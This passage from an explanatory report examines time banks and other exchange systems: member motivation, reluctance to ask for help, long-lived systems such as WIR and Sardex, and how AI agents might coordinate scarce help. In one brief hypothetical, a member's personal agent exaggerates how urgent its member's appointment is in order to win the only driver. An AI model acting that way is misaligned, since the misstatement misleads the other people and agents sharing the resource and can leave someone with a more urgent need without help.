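The directory is the easiest place to start using AI because it needs constant work and mistakes are easy to correct. An AI could have kept the Media Time Bank's listings current while the bank looked for new leaders, and answered newcomers who didn't know whom to ask. This might have kept the scheme running for another year, though it would not have replaced the founder. An AI could also interview a coordinator who plans to leave and write instructions for the next one. Those instructions would need to leave out members' illnesses and family troubles unless those members agreed to share them.

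Reference checks and introductions need more caution. An AI can match Lena, who needs a lift, with Omar, who is free, but a coordinator may know that Omar drives too fast for her. Food Drop's software for food banks divides the work sensibly by sending the messages and leaving a person to accept the load.

Some work would lose its point if a machine did it. In 2026 Timebanking UK described a woman in Somersham whose husband died after four months in hospital with cancer. The time bank's organisers stayed in touch throughout, and volunteers arranged flowers and served drinks at his funeral. Afterwards they offered to sit with her while she dealt with the paperwork from his death. An AI could have helped her finish the forms sooner, but she would still have been doing them alone.

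### The new work AI brings

Somebody has to check what the AI produces. An error in a newsletter is embarrassing, but the scheme could lose its funding over an invented figure in a grant report, so the coordinator would still need to read the report closely. Checking an unfamiliar draft can take longer than expected.

AI also makes it easy to send too many messages. Suppose a coordinator writes 30 a week at four minutes each, and one in five brings a reply that takes three minutes to handle. That adds up to 138 minutes a week. If AI writes the drafts and the coordinator checks each in one minute, the total falls to 48 minutes. But if the scheme then sends 100 messages a week, the total rises to 160. Members would also have three times as much to read, and many would stop reading.

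Free software often takes up staff time, so Fitzgerald and gieryn advise time banks to compare a program's fee with the hours that staff lose to bad tools. An AI service at £20 a month would cost £240 a year, or 2 percent of the grant to each Cambridgeshire time bank. If the coordinator earned £15 an hour, the service would have to save 16 hours a year to cover its fee. Saving a volunteer's time doesn't free any money, so a group funded by bake sales would still have to raise the £240.

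A scheme may have nobody who feels responsible for it, and this is the hardest problem to notice. Xu and colleagues argue that members treat their membership casually when they think a leader will handle everything. An AI that replies to every email could encourage this attitude. When the leadership of Hour Exchange in Portland, Maine, changed, several members realised that the scheme needed them and offered to help. They might not have realised this if the website had kept sending reminders as usual.

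A time bank that has lost its coordinator but has an AI clerk could therefore look healthy for months. But if a member reported that a volunteer had frightened her, she could get a polite reply from the AI and no phone call from a person. Each of the AI's jobs should have a named person responsible for it, whose phone number members can find. If no one will take responsibility for a job, the scheme needs to recruit someone who will.

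### Who gets the hours that AI saves

Suppose a coordinator with 14 paid hours a week spends eight on paperwork and six with members. If AI cut the paperwork to three hours, including the time spent checking its work, the coordinator could spend 11 hours with members. But the funder could instead cut the post to nine hours, which would still leave only six for members.

A funder who thinks of the coordinator as an administrator might abolish the post. Councils should be wary of that, because Stevenage started with the software and then went looking for a coordinator. Before adopting AI, a time bank would do well to agree that the hours saved will go to members, and to say so in the grant application.

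For an unpaid coordinator, the best use of the time AI saves may be a free weekend. Most New Zealand coordinators wanted more time with members, but in Cambridgeshire that part of the job also included the people whose needs kept coordinators awake. If AI removes the easier tasks, a coordinator could end up spending every working hour with people who are ill, lonely or grieving. Some of the saved time would be better spent on rest, or on training a second person to share those visits.

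Dull tasks can also lead to useful conversations. A coordinator who rings a member to check a directory entry may learn that he still mends bicycles and that his wife has just gone into hospital. If an AI texts him instead, he confirms the entry with one tap and nobody hears about his wife. The AI could update most entries by text and give the coordinator a short weekly list of members whom nobody has spoken to lately, so that they still get a call.

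## Why members take part and why they hesitate to ask

Coordinators can introduce members only if somebody asks for help, and many members ask for less help than they want. Collom (2007), in *The Motivations, Engagement, Satisfaction, Outcomes, and Demographics of Time Bank Participants*, surveyed an American time bank with 505 individual members, of whom 233 answered. Fifty-six percent wanted to provide services more often, and 59 percent said they took part less than they might because other members didn't call them. Yet three-quarters wanted to receive services more often.

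### What members say they want

Collom gave members 30 possible reasons for joining and asked how much each had mattered, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a great extent). Collom then asked how far the time bank had provided the same things.

| Reason | Importance on joining | How far the time bank delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Getting services they needed | 3.38 | 2.59 |
| Acting on their values | 3.36 | 3.02 |
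| Helping others | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| Getting things they would rather not pay for | 3.14 | 2.76 |
| Learning skills, building trust, helping the local economy | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Independence from government and big companies | 2.65 | 2.33 |
| Company and self-esteem | 2.32 | 2.33 |

Members' top reasons for taking part were practical. This fits their circumstances, since more than half lived in households with incomes under $30,000 a year. Feeling less lonely ranked 29th of the 30 reasons, though people may not like to admit to loneliness in a survey.

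Members were also most disappointed with how well the time bank met their needs. The score of 2.59 is rough, because it combines two questions that got rather different answers. It may also be too high, because anyone the time bank had failed completely had probably left before the survey.

Most members want both help they can't afford (needs) and a better society (values). On needs, 82.9 percent of members scored at least 3, and on values 82.5 percent did, so at least 65 percent must have scored that high on both.

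Members of other schemes join for a different mix of reasons. Collom cites a British time bank where 78 percent of members joined to help others and 44 percent to get help for themselves. In 26 British LETS, 70 percent joined for economic reasons and 25 percent for ideological ones.

Organisers can misjudge what people want. Bellotti, Ambard and colleagues (2015), in *A muddle of models of motivation for using peer-to-peer economy systems*, interviewed organisers and users of sharing services, some of them commercial (68 interviews covering 43 services, according to Shareable). The organisers most often thought people took part for the sake of community or a better society. Recipients mostly talked about getting what they needed, and providers about payment. Both groups often mentioned social connection, especially at non-profit services.

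Time-bank members may be more idealistic than people who rent out their cars, but the research method also matters. People can easily tick a statement such as "create a better society" on Collom's list, whereas an interview depends more on what they bring up themselves.

Organisers and members may also value different kinds of social contact. Guillemot and Privat (2019), in *The role of technology in collaborative consumer communities*, interviewed managers of 23 LETS in Brittany, who considered face-to-face meetings central to their schemes. In Collom's time bank, 73 percent of members never or hardly ever went to social events, but 84 percent looked forward, at least to some extent, to talking with their trading partner, and only 17 percent wanted trades to be more anonymous. These members seem to have liked socialising most when it was part of getting something done.

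Stated interest is a poor guide to who will join. *Willingness, motivators and barriers to time bank participation* (Azizan, Che and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies without grading their quality. In one, 83 percent of the Chinese university students surveyed were interested in time banking, and in another, 71 percent of Thais aged 18 to 23 were. But *Coordinating Community Cooperation* (Carroll, Shih and colleagues, 2016) cites American research in which only about 3 percent of members were younger than 25. The countries differ, but saying yes on a questionnaire also doesn't commit a student to joining.

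Free time can also be a poor predictor of willingness to join. One study in the review found that older people with three to five free hours a day were more willing to join an online time bank, while those with six or more were less willing.

### When members want different things from the same trade

Suppose Ruth and Dev are painting Lena's kitchen, which she needs finished by Friday. Dev joined the time bank for company and would like to stop for a long lunch. Ruth joined because she believes everyone's hours should count equally, and she is hurt when Lena asks whether somebody faster is available. All three have good reasons for taking part, but a rule that suits one of them will annoy another. If lunch counts as work, Lena would spend time credits on Dev's socializing, but if it doesn't, Dev may feel that the time bank is just another job.

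The same conflict underlies the dispute over valuing everyone's hours equally, which Shih and colleagues found between practical and idealistic members. It also affects what people offer. Perez-Vega and Miguel cite research on highly skilled members who refused to offer coding or legal advice and preferred to try manual or creative work. Others treated the time bank as a charity and gave help without taking any.

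Software can favour one group without anyone meaning it to. If an AI ranks helpers by how quickly they finish, Lena benefits and Dev gets fewer invitations. The AI should instead ask each person what they want from a particular trade, because the same member may want speed when a pipe bursts and conversation when learning Spanish.

Perez-Vega and Miguel also cite an observation that operators of commercial time-bank platforms may prefer to limit friendliness between members, since people who trade together regularly tend to bypass the platform. An AI system judged by the number of recorded trades could develop the same bias.

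### Helping someone who may never help you back

Ruth mends Omar's fence, and Lena later teaches Ruth Spanish. Sociologists call it generalised exchange when someone helps one person and later gets help from another. Neighbours did this long before anyone kept a ledger, using gossip to learn who deserved help.

A little algebra shows when gossip is enough. Suppose helping costs *c* and is worth *b* to the person who receives it, and members refuse to help anyone they know to be a shirker. Let *q* be the chance that one member knows another's record. For each favour they need, people who always help gain *b* and give up *c* in return. Shirkers give up nothing, but they get help only from those who don't know their record, so they gain (1 − *q*) × *b* on average. Helping pays better when

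*q* > *c* / *b*.

In 2006, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak included this condition among five rules for the evolution of cooperation. If an hour of help is worth an hour and a half of one's own work, *c*/*b* is two-thirds, so members must know one another's record at least two times in three. People on one street might know one another that well, but members of a 237-person scheme who each receive help about twice a year could not. A ledger that everyone can consult raises *q* to almost 1.

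This is the best argument for keeping accounts, and it assumes that people help only when they benefit. Harvey, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial exchange systems*, found that reciprocity was rare in systems for giving, lending and sharing skills, and advised designers not to rely on it. When people did reciprocate, they often did so through a different kind of exchange, as when somebody lends a drill and later gets a lesson. A time bank's ledger wouldn't show the lesson as a return, because it doesn't record the loan of the drill.

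Critics also fear that a ledger turns favours into transactions. The Louisiana members who thought it selfish to expect something back felt this strongly. But recording credits can free people from a vaguer and more uncomfortable debt. When Omar pays Ruth three credits, he no longer has to wonder whether he has thanked her enough.

Collom asked members how likely they would be to continue if everyone volunteered and nobody earned credits. Their answers were almost evenly divided.

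| Likelihood of continuing without credits | Share of members |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 23.5% |
| A little | 29.5% |
| Somewhat | 23.5% |
| Very likely | 23.5% |

The question was hypothetical, so some who said "not at all" might have stayed. Still, abolishing credits would risk losing many members. But 44 percent had at some time helped without claiming their credits, so insisting on credits would ignore how these members behave.

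A scheme can allow both credits and gifts. Carroll and colleagues propose software that lets members who work for a charity either take the credits or donate the hours back. Members who help neighbours could have the same choice. Ruth could record her help with the fence as a gift, so that the coordinator would have a record of it but Omar would not be in debt.

### Whether rewards put helpers off

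Psychologists and economists have tested the fear that payment makes people less willing to help. In a study James Heyman and Dan Ariely published in 2004, students estimated how likely other students would be to help load a sofa into a van. They expected less help for a reward of 50 cents than for no reward, but offering a chocolate bar did not lower their estimates. In a related experiment, though, mentioning the price of the sweets made people respond as they did to cash.

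Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had found something similar in 2000 among Israeli pupils who collected money for charity. Pupils who received 1 percent of what they raised collected less than those who received nothing. Those who received 10 percent collected more than the 1 percent group, but no more than the unpaid group.

These experiments suggest that a small payment can be worse than none, because people then consider whether the job is worth the money. But the tasks were brief, and in the sofa experiment students only guessed what others would do. A credit for an hour of help may also feel more like the chocolate bar than the cash. If so, a LETS runs a greater risk than a time bank, because its units are priced in pounds or dollars.

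Evidence from Hong Kong suggests the opposite. *Promoting Late-Life Volunteering With Timebanking* (Lu, Chui and colleagues, 2024) followed 230 volunteers aged 50 or over for a year. Volunteers in three districts earned a credit for each hour, and those in three others earned nothing. Each credit was worth HK$20, about US$2.60, and bought day trips, cookies and restaurant coupons instead of a neighbour's help. Both groups started at about 1.8 hours a week. After a year, the volunteers with credits had increased their weekly hours by 1.37 more than the others had. Credits did not raise the share of people who did any volunteering.

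A reward of less than three dollars an hour apparently encouraged people who already volunteered. In focus groups, members described the rewards as recognition and respect, which may be why the small sum did not insult them.

But this was not a randomised trial, and the volunteers with credits had more reason to log their hours in the app. They were also more likely to drop out (35 percent against 25 percent), and some of those who left may have disliked the rewards. Members who used a reward themselves volunteered about two hours a week more than those who didn't, but this can't show that the rewards motivated them, because they had to volunteer to earn one.

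### Why asking is harder than giving

More than half of the Hong Kong volunteers with credits never claimed a reward. Some told Lu and colleagues that they did not want rewards to affect their reasons for volunteering, and others struggled with the app. A few wanted the rewards they had earned but feared that even asking a social worker how to claim one would make them look greedy.

Asking a neighbour for help is more exposing than offering it. Someone who offers an hour of gardening chooses the job and the day and looks generous, while the person asking admits to needing help, risks being refused, and has to let a stranger see the state of the garden. Carroll and colleagues cite a study of Kassi, a Finnish service for giving and sharing, in which people felt uncomfortable about receiving because it left them indebted. They also note that arranging a trade with a stranger who may not turn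 up can be awkward.

*Assessing timebanking use and coordination* (Yuan, Hanrahan and Carroll, 2018) reports a survey across more than 120 American time banks. Members who felt positive about requests were more likely to intend to make one, but feeling positive about offers did not predict an intention to make offers. This may be because almost everyone approves of giving, including people who don't plan to give. If so, a newsletter that praises generosity will change little, while one that makes requests seem normal might help. The survey measured intentions at a single time, so it can't show that changing someone's attitude would lead them to ask.

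Few of Collom's members said they felt uncomfortable asking people they didn't know, and fewer than one in ten preferred only to give. By far the most common obstacle was being too busy, which 83 percent mentioned. Some may have found it easier to say they were busy than shy. But searching a list, ringing three people and agreeing a time also takes effort, and 47 percent said other members were hard to reach.

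People also expect more refusals than they get. In 2008 Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake reported an experiment in which students had to persuade five strangers to fill in a questionnaire. The students expected to approach about 20 people but needed to approach only about 10. Askers think about the trouble they are causing and overlook how awkward it is to refuse. The result is encouraging for anyone afraid to ask, but some people who agreed may have done so reluctantly, which would be a poor outcome for a time bank.

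Coordinators can help members see a request as something that benefits others too. Carroll and colleagues suggest giving each member an activity report that lists the requests they made as well as the services they provided, because a request gives someone else the chance to contribute.

### An agent that asks on your behalf

A personal agent could spare members much of this discomfort. For example, if Lena needs a lift on Tuesday, she could tell her agent, which would check privately with other members' agents. If Dev is busy, he wouldn't have to make an excuse, and Lena wouldn't hear him turn her down. An agent could also have told the Hong Kong volunteers how to claim a reward without a social worker watching.

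But requests through an agent may be easier to refuse. Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns reported in 2017 that requests to strangers to complete a survey were 34 times as effective in person as by email. The strangers had reason to distrust a link from someone they had never met, so the gap should be much smaller between members of a time bank. Still, when Lena rings, Dev can hear that the appointment worries her. When agents can send any number of requests without effort, a request is no longer evidence that the sender cares about the answer.

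Who writes the message matters as well as who delivers it. In an experiment published online in 2023, Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei asked 208 adults to imagine writing to a friend about something personal. Those who learned that the friend had used AI to improve the reply thought the friend had made less effort, and felt less satisfied with the friendship. Help from another person had a similar effect, so participants objected to outsourcing in general.

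In a 2025 study, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 professionals a manager's message congratulating a team. 83 percent thought the manager was sincere when AI had helped only a little, compared with between 40 and 52 percent when it had written most of the message. Both studies used imagined messages, and neither included a request to a neighbour. The results probably apply more to thanks than to requests. Dev needs only the time and address of Lena's appointment, and won't mind who typed them. But people value a note of thanks because somebody took the trouble to write it, so neither person would gain anything if their agents exchanged thanks for them.

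An agent could therefore find out who is free and willing, then leave Lena to ring Dev herself. She would already know that he was likely to say yes, which removes most of the risk of asking. They would still have the kind of conversation that most members in Collom's study looked forward to. A member who is ill, deaf or very anxious may want the agent to do the talking, and should be able to choose that.

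### When members ask AI instead of one another

Members of time banks have long traded language lessons, translation, computer help and advice about forms. AI now supplies all of these at any hour, for little or nothing, and nobody has to feel indebted to it. But it can't drive a member to the hospital, mend a fence or help someone wash.

The clearest evidence that people turn from volunteers to AI comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and earn reputation points. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that activity on the site fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with forums on mathematics, a subject early versions of ChatGPT handled badly.

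Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen, also in 2024, found that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, but found no sign of a similar decline in programmers' groups on Reddit. They suggest that stronger social ties protected the Reddit groups. Such ties may also protect a time bank when conversation is part of the service. Ruth might keep going to Lena for Spanish because she likes Lena, but take her tax form to a chatbot.

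Friends can also send one another to AI. In a 2025 study, Irene Hou and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven universities. Students who asked classmates for help were often told to try ChatGPT, and some felt more isolated as a result. The sample is small, but it shows how refusing can become easier, because a classmate who is too busy no longer has to say so and can instead make a suggestion that sounds helpful.

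No comparable figures exist for time banks. If members do switch to AI, most will get answers faster, but AI will not provide the services they complain are missing. When Collom asked which services members wanted but couldn't get, they most often named home repair, followed by housekeeping, car repair, dental work and yard work. Carroll and colleagues describe the same mismatch, with plenty of people to give guitar lessons but too few who have a car or will cut firewood.

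Members who can't do physical work would lose the most. Someone who is housebound can translate a letter or listen to a beginner practise Spanish, and earn the credits to pay for a lift. If neighbours take those requests to AI, that person still needs the lift but has less to offer in return. Mizushima and Cahn had these members most in mind, and replacing their help with AI would return them to only receiving help.

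AI could also make some trades possible by translating between two neighbours who share no language, or by guiding a nervous member through changing somebody else's tap washer. Coordinators could look for work that AI does badly and frail members do well, such as ringing someone after an operation or sitting with a child who is practising the piano.

Some members may turn to AI for company too. In 2025 researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week study of 981 people who used ChatGPT. Heavier daily users tended to be lonelier and to spend less time with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants decided how much to use it, so it's unclear whether heavy use isolated people or lonely people used the chatbot more.

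Only 11 percent of the members in Collom's study thought that losing their time bank would have a moderate or large effect on their social lives, so for most of them an AI companion would replace little of what the time bank provided. A coordinator should worry more about the 11 percent, and call them if they stop making requests.

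## What longer-lived exchange systems did differently

The explanations so far are thin markets, unspent credits, scarce skills and exhausted coordinators, and most come from schemes that stayed small or shut down. If these explanations are right, systems that grew large or lasted for decades should have found ways around these problems.

We can test this against four systems. WIR, a Swiss currency for small businesses, dates from 1934. Sardex connects firms in Sardinia. American food banks bid for donated food with their own currency, called shares. In the Swiss city of St Gallen, people earn hours by helping the elderly and save those hours for their own old age.

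| | WIR | Sardex | Food-bank shares | St Gallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Online market, magazine, mailings | Paid brokers | Auctions twice a day | Local care organisations |
| Unpaid debts | Credit checks and mortgages | A signed contract to supply goods | Little borrowing | Members work first |
| Supply of credit | Loans and overdrafts | Overdrafts | Head office gives out shares by need | Hours worked, up to 750 each |
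| Prices | Set by sellers, in francs | Same as in euros | Set by bids | One hour, one credit |
| Who pays to run it | Members, through fees and interest | Members, through fees | The food-bank network | The city and charities |

### WIR, a currency with a bank behind it

A WIR franc counts as one Swiss franc, but the bank that issues it won't exchange it for one. Most WIR francs enter circulation when the bank, a cooperative, makes cheap loans to small firms, according to moneyland.ch's *WIR Franc*. A roofer might borrow 20,000 WIR francs to pay a carpenter, who then spends them at a hotel. The roofer must earn WIR francs from other members to repay the loan.

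*Complementary Credit Networks and Macro-Economic Stability* (Stodder, 2009) describes WIR's other rules. Each member has an individual overdraft limit and pays no interest on short overdrafts. For each sale within the network, members must settle at least 30 percent in WIR. In 1973 the bank shut out large businesses and stopped members from selling spare WIR for Swiss francs at a discount.

That ban kept WIR inside the network, but it didn't make a WIR franc worth as much as a Swiss franc. In 2008 Stodder compared the prices of 20 used cars on the WIR website with British asking prices for the same models. The WIR prices were 47 percent higher on average, and only two cars were cheaper in WIR. British prices are an imperfect benchmark for Swiss cars, but ordinary car prices were lower in Switzerland than in Britain, so the comparison probably understates the gap.

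WIR grew from 814 accounts in 1948 to nearly 83,000 in 1997. Turnover peaked at 2.5 billion francs in 1993, or about 33,000 francs per account.

WIR's long record can also be used to test whether people use a second currency more when ordinary money is short, as Michael Linton assumed in the Comox Valley. Stodder compared WIR turnover with the Swiss economy from 1948 to 2003 and found that they grew together in the long run but moved in opposite directions in the short run. When economic growth was one percentage point lower, WIR turnover grew about three-quarters of a point faster the next year, though some of this reversed the year after.

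Turnover also rose after increases in unemployment, but this effect was much weaker from 1973 on. Before then, WIR trade also tended to grow when the money supply tightened, but that tendency disappeared. Stodder suspects the cause was the ban on discount sales, which made WIR a poorer substitute for francs, but notes that the world economy changed in many other ways then. The results for economic growth are less consistent, with one of the three versions showing a larger effect after 1973 than before.

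If businesses turn to WIR when money is tight, they should lose interest when money is cheap, and this seems to have happened. Turnover fell by a third between 1993 and 2003. Customers' WIR deposits fell from about 904 million francs in 1994 to 352 million at the end of 2025, according to Bank WIR's *Finanzbericht Geschäftsjahr 2025*. They shrank by about 9 percent in each of the last two years, a rate that would halve them again in seven or eight years. In its customer magazine, Bank WIR (2025) blamed low interest rates for the fall in demand in 2024. A cheap loan in WIR is less attractive when businesses can also borrow cheaply in francs, which they can spend anywhere.

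The bank itself is doing well. It made a profit of 17.7 million francs in 2025 and held 4.4 billion in ordinary Swiss-franc deposits, more than twelve times its WIR deposits. Fees for clearing WIR payments brought in 6.1 million, while the whole bank's operating costs were 69.8 million. Those fees rose by 4.8 percent, but Bank WIR (2026) attributes this to a promotion that ended the year before, so it doesn't signal a revival. Members still get 500 WIR francs of free credit a year to advertise to one another, but the magazine that carries many of the adverts went from twelve issues a year to six in 2026 (WIRinfo, 2025).

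WIR handles default as other banks do. It sorts borrowers into thirteen risk grades and usually asks for property as security, which a borrower who stops paying can lose. Mortgages made up 83 percent of its WIR lending at the end of 2025.

### Sardex and credits that come back round

A business that joins Sardex signs a contract stating how much it is prepared to sell for credits, and its overdraft limit depends on that amount. This helps ensure that credits will buy something. Members can leave at any time, but they must first bring their balance to zero by selling or buying.

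In *Cyclic motifs in the Sardex monetary network*, Iosifidis and Charette analysed every trade between businesses in 2013 and 2014. The 1,477 firms made 48,170 trades, or about 33 per firm. Half the firms had at least ten trading partners, whereas nearly half the members of the Portland West time bank had only one.

The researchers looked for cycles like the one Ruth, Omar and Lena formed. Sardex had many more cycles than random networks in which each firm kept the same number of partners. A few firms took part in a large share of Sardex's cycles.

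Firms that belonged to many cycles traded more and had healthier accounts. The table compares links or firms whose cycle counts differ by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread.

| Cycles | More trade between two linked firms | Smaller average credit or debit |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 5% | 14% |
| Four firms | | 30% |
| Five firms | 12% | |

Chains of trade that didn't close had no such benefit, and firms that belonged to many of them tended to have larger credits or debits. This matters to a scheme's managers because extra sales along an open chain leave one firm with credits it can't spend and another with a debt it can't work off. Across the network, the share of firms using more than 90 percent of their credit or debit limit fell by half in two years.

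Part of this is arithmetic, because a firm's balance moves back towards zero when credits it spent return to it. Well-run firms may also attract more partners and watch their accounts more closely. Iosifidis and Charette adjusted for a firm's type of business, turnover and time in the network, and found that cycles in 2013 were also associated with better results in 2014, but they don't claim that the cycles caused those results. Sardex's brokers could test this more directly by choosing some introductions at random, though each new partnership would also affect other firms' trade and make the comparison less clear.

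Sardex's present size is unclear. Shridhar and Lee (2025) still cite Sardex and Sarafu as examples of the association between cycles and faster circulation, but the detailed evidence comes from the years when Sardex grew fastest.

### A currency for food banks

Feeding America's head office sends donated food to about 200 food banks. Until 2005 it used a queue. When a food bank reached the front, head office offered it the next truckload and gave it a few hours to decide. A pound of potatoes counted the same as a pound of chicken. Head office also didn't know what each food bank already had from local donors, so it could end up offering potatoes to a food bank in Idaho, where they were already plentiful.

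A group of food-bank directors and University of Chicago academics, including the economist Canice Prendergast, replaced the queue with auctions. Head office gives each food bank shares to bid for truckloads, based on how many poor people it serves. Each night, head office redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again by need. This prevents the slow drain of scrip that troubled the Capitol Hill co-op. Small food banks can borrow shares to bid for an expensive load. Bids can go below zero, so a food bank can earn shares by taking something nobody else wants.

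One of the directors, John Arnold, objected at first that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets. But the shares gave poor areas more buying power, and the bids let food banks choose what they lacked. A food bank with plenty of local vegetables could save its shares for pasta or cereal.

Prendergast reported in 2022 that donations to the system, which allocates about 300 million pounds of food a year, rose by more than 100 million pounds after the change. He also estimated that better matching raised the value of the food by 21 percent. Donors had a good reason to give more, since a company with a truckload of yoghurt needs to move it quickly. But he measured the rise in donations by comparing the years before and after the change, so other factors may have contributed.

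Feeding America is still operating in 2026, and its auctions were still running when Prendergast published those results. The auctions solve a narrower problem than a time bank does. Most of the food comes from outside donors, so food banks don't have to earn shares by supplying one another. A food bank that never has anything to offer can keep buying as long as head office keeps giving it shares.

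### Hours that a city guarantees

Members of the care scheme in St Gallen give help now and may not need any themselves for twenty years, by which time the people they helped will have died, so they depend on strangers who haven't joined yet. The city guarantees the hours they have earned, whereas the Volunteer Labour Bank in Osaka asked its members to trust that newcomers would keep coming.

The scheme began in 2014 under a foundation that the city set up with churches and charities. Organisations that already work with old people introduce them to helpers, who mostly keep them company, drive them and do small jobs around the house. Nobody goes into debit, so members can't leave owing hours. The city bears the risk that too few helpers will join later.

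A limit of 750 hours per person keeps that risk manageable. If 100 members saved the maximum, they would hold 75,000 hours. If the scheme then failed and the city hired people at 30 francs an hour to honour the credits, it would pay 2.25 million francs. A city could afford that, but it is far more than a committee of volunteers could pay.

It is unclear how many hours members have saved by 2026. Even someone who joined at 60 in the first year would be only 72, so the scheme is better evidence of how a guarantee can work than of whether one lasts.

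### Survivors compared with schemes that closed

All four systems have paid staff and an established organisation to run them. But Hounslow LETS, Portland West and the time banks in Galicia had sponsors too, and sponsors can keep a scheme open only while they fund it.

Members of WIR and Sardex trade enough to cover the cost of running the systems, so neither depends on a sponsor's goodwill. A 5 percent fee on purchases would raise nearly 2 million euros on the 38.8 million euros of turnover that Iosifidis and Charette report for Sardex by the end of 2014. The same fee would raise £115 a year from the average British LETS, where 72 members each bought £32 worth a year, and that wouldn't pay a broker for even a day or two.

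Few of the small schemes closed because members left owing hours, so making debts legally enforceable would not have saved many of them. Enforcement matters more for growth than for survival. The average Sardex trade was worth about 800 euros, and a builder is unlikely to accept that much credit from strangers unless somebody is checking what they owe.

Regular needs seem more important. A restaurant has to buy food, cleaning and repairs every month, whatever its owner thinks of community currencies. According to WIRinfo (2025), many of the firms in the canton of Aargau that deal with WIR's bank are in building and property. Builders constantly buy from one another. The average member of a New Zealand time bank received help about twice a year, but food banks need deliveries all the time, and many old people need company or a lift every week.

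Businesses also differ from households in ways that new rules would not change. A hotel with an empty room loses little by selling it for credits, whereas a nurse's spare hour may be her only rest that day. Firms borrow routinely, and few owners feel the shame that some Hounslow members felt about a debt of 100 cranes. Nobody judges WIR by how many friendships it produces, so a time bank that copied its rules might trade more and still disappoint members who joined for company.

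These four systems were also chosen because they succeeded, so their common features may look more important than they are. If half of all new schemes had paid staff, and staff made no difference to survival, there would be a one in sixteen chance that four randomly chosen survivors all had paid staff. A fair comparison would include business networks that had brokers and contracts but closed. Stodder argues that WIR could work elsewhere because it operates across three language regions, but notes that nobody seems to have matched its scale.

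WIR's deposits keep falling even though it still has staff, business members, enforceable debts and a sound bank behind it. Those features may have helped it last for nine decades, but they can't create demand for a second currency when the national one is easy to borrow.

### What AI could supply cheaply

Brokerage is the best candidate for AI. In Sardex, 1,477 firms could form about 2.2 million buyer-and-seller pairs, and fewer than 14,000 of them had traded. No human broker could consider all the others. Software could look for a missing trade that would turn an open chain into a cycle. For example, it could match a printer who has surplus credits with an indebted caterer who could cook for the printer's staff. Iosifidis and Charette propose that brokers make such introductions. An AI could then write to both firms, explain what each would gain and arrange a call.

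However, the fees in a small LETS would not pay for brokerage even if AI cut its cost tenfold. If a broker costs £30,000 a year and an AI system could do the same work for £3,000, the £115 in fees would cover only 4 percent of the lower cost. Cheaper brokerage would help most where trade is already substantial. A network that would once have needed 1,000 businesses to run without a grant might need only 200.

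AI could also make credit checks cheaper. It could read a business's accounts, invoices and trading history every month and warn when the firm's debit was growing faster than its sales. This is harder for a retired couple in a time bank, who may have made only three trades. Credit checks also only predict who will pay, and WIR's bank combines its risk grades with mortgages because some predictions will be wrong.

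The savings also take time to arrive. Bank WIR reports that its non-staff costs rose by 7.8 percent in 2025, partly because of investments in AI, new online banking and a pensions app.

AI can't replace the legal powers behind these systems. It can draft a contract and send reminders, but a court has to enforce the debt, and somebody has to own property worth pledging. AI can't replace a guarantee either. It could forecast how many people in St Gallen will want their hours back in 2040, which would help the city decide how much to promise. But if the helpers didn't come, an 80-year-old would still need someone with the money to pay for others.

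AI also can't give members recurring needs, but it could help a new scheme find out whether they have any. Most schemes ask newcomers what they can offer. An AI could first ask what help they need every week, who provides it now and what they pay for it. If most people in Hounslow had named childcare and home repairs, the council could have checked whether anyone would provide them before it printed a directory.

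## One AI for the whole group or one for each member

A scheme can use one shared AI to arrange lifts and repairs for all its members, or each member can have a personal AI agent. The choice matters most when two members want the same scarce help.

### Two patients and one driver

Suppose Lena and Dev both need a lift at ten on Tuesday, to hospitals on opposite sides of town, and Omar is the only driver free. If Lena misses her scan, she will wait six weeks for another. Dev could move his physiotherapy session to Thursday, when Omar is also free.

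A shared coordinator receives both requests. It can ask Lena and Dev whether their appointments can move, send Omar to Lena, and book him for Dev on Thursday. It can also note that Dev gave way and put him first next time.

A personal agent has access only to its own member's plans. If Lena's and Dev's agents both write to Omar's agent and it accepts the first request, Lena's scan depends on whose agent wrote first. In a LETS, Dev's agent could also offer Omar a higher price. A time bank rules that out, but Dev's agent could still exaggerate how urgent the physiotherapy is. The two agents could instead share their members' plans and find the Thursday solution themselves. The case against personal agents depends on how often they fail to do this.

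### What happened in simulations

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 simulated scenarios where people with different goals shared something scarce. In one version, a single agent served everybody. In the others, each person had their own agent, and the agents either could or could not message one another. Each scenario usually ran 20 times per version, with up to five recent models.

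The table gives average results for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. The separate agents in the table could exchange messages.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
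| Machines that test code before a deadline | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or made a joint booking, and one member had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

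The clinic's problem is most like Lena and Dev's. Its calendar was full, so an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone's routine appointment, and then had to find that person another time. When patients gave all the facts in one call, separate agents running on GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 93 percent of the time, close to the single agent's 97 percent. When the facts arrived over several calls, the separate agents' success rate fell to 57 percent, while the single agent's dropped only to 93 percent.

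Missing information doesn't explain all the failures. In 80 percent of the cases that Opus 5's agents missed after scattered calls, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. The agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day rather than change a routine appointment.

Messages between agents didn't always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents scored 81 percent without messages and 70 percent with them in comparable runs, though the agents without messages could still read shared patient notes. In the computing task, which had no such notes, agents without messages achieved only 7 percent of the best result.

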